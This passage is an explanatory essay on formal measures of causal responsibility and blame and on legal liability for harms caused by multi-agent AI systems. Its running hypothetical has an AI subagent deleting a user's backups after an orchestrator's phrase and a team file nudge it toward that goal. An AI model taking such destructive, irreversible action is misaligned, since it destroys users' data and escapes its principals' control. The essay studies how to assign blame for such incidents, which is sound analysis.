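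The degrees in the second case add up to 6, so they are not shares of a total. This is a drawback for a manager who wants percentages, but it lets the measure distinguish two situations that the Shapley value treats alike. Each text has a degree of 1 if the subagent deletes backups only when both the phrase and the file are present, and a degree of 1/2 if either text would have been enough.

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 result and someone on the winning side of a 100–99 result both have a degree of 1, although the second voter could fairly point out that 99 other people voted the same way.

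The degree of responsibility also depends on which changes we allow. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes two voters on the same side, one with a block of eight votes and the other with three. If the first voter has to cast all eight together, the second can't affect the result and has a degree of 0. If the first voter is allowed to split the block 4–4, the second would decide the result after such a split, and so has a degree of 1/2.

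### What the person knew

The degree of responsibility is defined for a situation in which the facts are known. To allow for uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility. To calculate it, we list the situations that the person considered possible before acting, multiply the degree of responsibility in each situation by the probability of that situation, and add the results.

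Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. None of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

In the simplified backup example, an engineer who adds "fix what you can" to the orchestrator's instructions might think there is a 10% chance that the subagent will load a file blaming old backups. The phrase has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the subagent loads the file and 0 if it doesn't, so the engineer's degree of blame is 0.1. If the company has documented that every subagent loads the project files, a critic could reply that the engineer should have read the documentation and that the degree of blame is therefore close to 1.

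The definition leaves open which beliefs to use when assessing blame. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. If the doctor didn't know of the danger, the degree of blame is 0, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about it from the medical literature. They note that different legal theories have used what a person believed before acting, what the person should have believed, and what the person believes afterwards.

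### Blameworthiness and intention

Neither number takes account of what else the person could have done, or of what the person was trying to do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add both. They compare an action *a* with an alternative *a*′ by how much more likely *a* made the outcome:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *a*′))

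They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost more. If *c* is an action's cost and *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, the blameworthiness of *a* relative to *a*′ is

δ × [*N* − max(0, *c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*))]/*N*

The *degree of blameworthiness* is the highest value among all the alternatives. An alternative's value is reduced according to what the agent would have to sacrifice to choose it, which explains why we don't usually blame someone for not giving up their own life to save a stranger.

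With the team's file in the context, the phrase raises the deletion rate from 20% to 80%, so δ is 0.6. Suppose leaving the phrase out would cost 2 units more, because an engineer would have to read a report and make the repairs. The blameworthiness is then 0.6 × 8/10 = 0.48 if *N* is 10, and 0.3 if *N* is 4. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective.

Apart from the adjustment for cost, this is the phrase's average effect, so the engineer is equally blameworthy even if the subagent happens to leave the backups alone. But the probabilities in the formula should be those the engineer had, or ought to have had, at the time, so a rate that nobody could have known before the incident is poor evidence of fault.

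Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention much as Ward and colleagues later did, by asking whether the person would still have acted if the action had made no difference to the outcome. The answer can depend on which alternative the action is compared with. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay.

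Their treatment of a case by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt is harder to accept. Jones poisons Smith. If Jones had not done so, a man named Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith instead. The scheduled job that is ready to send the deletion instruction creates a similar situation. Suppose an employee who wants to destroy the backups sends the instruction first, unaware of the job. The employee causes and intends the deletion. But if we use the probabilities of someone who knew the job was certain to act, the employee's blameworthiness is 0, because no alternative would have made deletion less likely.

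Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this result reasonable and point out that such certainty is rare in practice. We could avoid the result by using the employee's own beliefs, but the same rule would excuse a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings. It seems better to treat blameworthiness as one of three parts of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention.

Groups raise another difficulty. Suppose ten teams each add a note blaming old backups, and any three notes are enough to make the subagent delete them. A team that expects the other nine to add their notes has a blameworthiness of about 0, yet the ten together could have prevented the deletion. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same problem with fishermen who exhaust a fish stock, and suggest treating the group as a single agent with a blameworthiness close to 1. To divide the group's blameworthiness among its members,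 they suggest using Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which would be 1/8 for each team. They leave the details to further research.

### Agents that act in turn

The voters in these examples act at the same time, but a subagent acts after reading what the orchestrator wrote. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that this difference should affect who counts as a cause.

They describe a bodyguard who can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. In a similar case with agents, an orchestrator can protect only one of two backup folders, and the subagent deletes the other. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the orchestrator's choice of folder is a cause of the loss, because if we hold fixed which folder the subagent tries to delete and imagine that the orchestrator had protected that one, nothing would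 have been lost. But the subagent would have deleted whichever folder was unprotected, so the orchestrator could not have prevented the loss by choosing differently.

Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this result by requiring that the cause and the surrounding conditions an investigator changes or holds fixed together contain nothing unnecessary. Changing the subagent's action alone would have prevented the loss, so the orchestrator's choice is not a cause. They also count an agent's action as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined case as it had when it acted. Otherwise, the action can only be one of the surrounding conditions.

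They then adapt Chockler and Halpern's measure to agents that take several actions. An agent's degree of responsibility is the largest value of *m*/*k* over all the causes, where *k* is the total number of actions in a cause and its surrounding conditions, and *m* is the number of actions in the cause that belong to that agent.

Under this version, a subagent can get a lower degree of responsibility because it would have persisted. Suppose a subagent deletes the backups on Monday but would otherwise have deleted them on Tuesday. To save the backups, we have to change both days' actions, so the subagent's degree is 1/2. A subagent that would have given up after Monday has a degree of 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose a family of alternatives that don't count an agent's own surrounding actions in its favour, under which both subagents get 1.

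To find out how much the definitions matter, they simulated 250 card games in which a team of two agents failed to win. In each round, the players bid cards for a prize, and the team with the higher total took it. Triantafyllou and colleagues calculated each agent's degree of responsibility using either the but-for test or the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, corrected the causes that broke their two requirements, and calculated it again. The largest combined change in the two agents' degrees ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the attribution method. The maximum possible was 200%, because each agent's degree can range from 0% to 100%.

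These figures come from the most affected games, so the change in a typical game may be much smaller. With the adapted Chockler-Halpern measure, removing causes with unnecessary parts changed the result in only one of the 250 games, although this measure was the most sensitive to the correction for information. Calling these changes "corrections" also assumes that the new requirements are right, but the simulations only show how far the definitions can disagree and don't establish which one is fair.

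Even when the causes are settled, the attribution method can change which agent looks more responsible. Under the new definition, one drawn game had 19 combinations of causes and alternatives. Methods that used less of this information gave most of the responsibility to one agent, while methods that used more shifted the responsibility to the other. A company that chooses its method after an incident could therefore pick one that favours it.

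In these games, Triantafyllou and colleagues knew every player's strategy and every random factor. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) considers games where the random factors have to be inferred. Triantafyllou and Radanovic sampled possible values for these factors and averaged the resulting degrees of responsibility. They found that in some cases a good approximation might be impossible even with unlimited computation, because the record of the game contained too little information about the random factors.

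### When a later choice breaks the chain

Courts in the English-speaking world usually divide causation into two parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the first as the but-for test and the second as *proximate cause*, which limits liability for remote, freakish or unforeseeable results.

The but-for test can be hard to apply when evidence is lacking. In one case, a sailor drowned after falling from a boat that should have had a life preserver but didn't. Deciding whether the missing life preserver made a difference meant guessing whether anyone would have thrown it in time and far enough. Nobody could repeat the accident with a life preserver on board, but engineers may be able to repeat an agent's run with a missing warning restored.

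A later human act can break the causal chain between an earlier person's act and the harm. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to state the principles behind such judgements. Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that they thought courts rely on distinctions people already make in ordinary life. In one of their cases, A throws a lit cigarette into the bracken near a forest and starts a fire. The fire is about to go out when B deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that B, not A, caused the forest fire.

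Chockler and Halpern reply that the answer depends on what B would have done without A's fire. If B would have started a fire anyway, A is not a cause. If B acted only because of A's fire, both are causes. They give A a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in the second case, but their own formula gives 1, because there would have been no forest fire without the cigarette. Their disagreement with Hart and Honoré is therefore larger than Chockler and Halpern suggest.

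According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later act breaks the chain only if it makes a significant difference to the harm and the person who does it:

- has a motive that the first person did not supply;
- is seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm or being reckless about it;
- acts voluntarily and without coercion;
- is a responsible agent, which excludes young children, for example.

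A subagent that decides to delete backups probably fails this test. The orchestrator's message gave it the aim of reducing the bill, and the law does not recognise the subagent as a responsible agent. An employee who noticed the subagent's plan and, out of spite, told it to delete every backup would be much more likely to pass.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, considered this question in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), a statement on non-deliberate harms from AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the final version compares the misuse of an AI system with a stabbing. The knife's maker is generally not liable, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation.

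The statement treats an AI system's own actions differently, concluding that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for them unless actions of that kind were unforeseeable. Courts are not bound by the statement, but Pinsent Masons expects it to be influential (*AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). Under the statement, foreseeability matters more than the source of the objective. If the company could have expected a subagent with delete access to remove backups, the company may be liable whether the aim came mainly from the phrase, the file or the model.

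### Liability for a delegate's acts

In law, an *agent* is a person who acts on behalf of another, the *principal*. An agent acting with authority can bind the principal. Under the related rule of *vicarious liability*, which American lawyers often call *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

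Neither the orchestrator nor the subagent is a legal person, so they are not legally principal and employee. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, vicarious liability therefore does not arise for an AI system's own acts. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses an AI system carelessly.

Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that current rules are written for one AI system with one developer. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Suppose one company's agent hands work to a second company's agent, which calls a third's, and the harm comes from how they interact. None of the companies can use that defense, but the law does not specify how to divide the liability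 among them. Rules about defective components also fit poorly, because no person chose the combination of agents in advance.

Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs of every handoff, verified identities that tie each agent to its developer, and clear rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. This would give that developer a reason to keep good records.

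A court could not tell from logs alone which message made the difference, so a useful rule would also require companies to save enough of each context for experts to rerun the agents. Srinivasan is less convincing in arguing that *respondeat superior* fails because nobody authorised the specific actions. Employers can be liable for acts they never authorised, and even for some they forbade. The larger obstacle is that an AI agent is not a person who can commit a legal wrong.

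### Is responsibility fair without a determinate source?

One view is that a person who sets up the conditions for harm can be responsible for it even if the objective has no single determinate source. This is fairly easy to defend in the backup example, since the phrase and the file were both causes of the objective. The user's loss also has causes that are not causes of the objective. If the subagent could not have deleted anything without permission from whoever configured its access, granting that permission was a but-for cause of the loss, even if it had no influence on the objective.

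The view becomes too broad if it covers everyone who made the harm possible, since even the company that rents out the servers set up conditions for the deletion. To hold someone at fault, we should be able to show that they could have foreseen the danger and name a safer option they could reasonably have taken. Requiring approval before any deletion would often be such an option.

One objection is that it is unfair to hold someone responsible without a demonstrated causal link. Many legal theorists hold that wrongdoers should compensate only the people they harmed. It is certainly false that all ten marksmen killed the prisoner. But someone can also be responsible by agreement, like the firm that took over the company's debts. Freshfields reports that contracts will generally be the main way to allocate liability within an AI supply chain. A company can also discipline an engineer for a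 reckless instruction that did no damage.

Demanding proof can be unfair to victims, too. In the English case of *Fairchild*, several employers had wrongly exposed workers to asbestos, and medical science could not show whose asbestos had caused their cancers. Under the ordinary test, every employer would have escaped liability. The court instead allowed claims against employers who had materially increased the risk. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* discusses this exception in connection with AI. The exception still requires a causal link, but to the risk of harm rather than the harm itself. The unfairness objection is strongest when someone must pay for a harm they neither agreed to pay for nor made more likely.

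Chockler and Halpern discuss a compromise in which someone who may have caused a harm pays in proportion to the chance that they did. Suppose a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. If the insecticide never prevents a cold, there is a one-third chance that it made the difference to any cold the neighbour catches, so the farmer would owe $100 for that cold. With a hundred such neighbours, the farmer would pay $100 for each of thirty colds, or $3,000, which is the cost of the ten extra colds. The total is fair, although most of the money goes to people who would have fallen ill anyway.

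The rule works less well when causes interact. By the same calculation, the owners of the orchestrator and of the team's file would each owe the user 75% of the loss, or 150% together. Courts usually deal with several wrongdoers through *joint and several liability*, which lets the victim recover the whole loss once, from any of them. The two owners would still have to agree on how to divide the payment.
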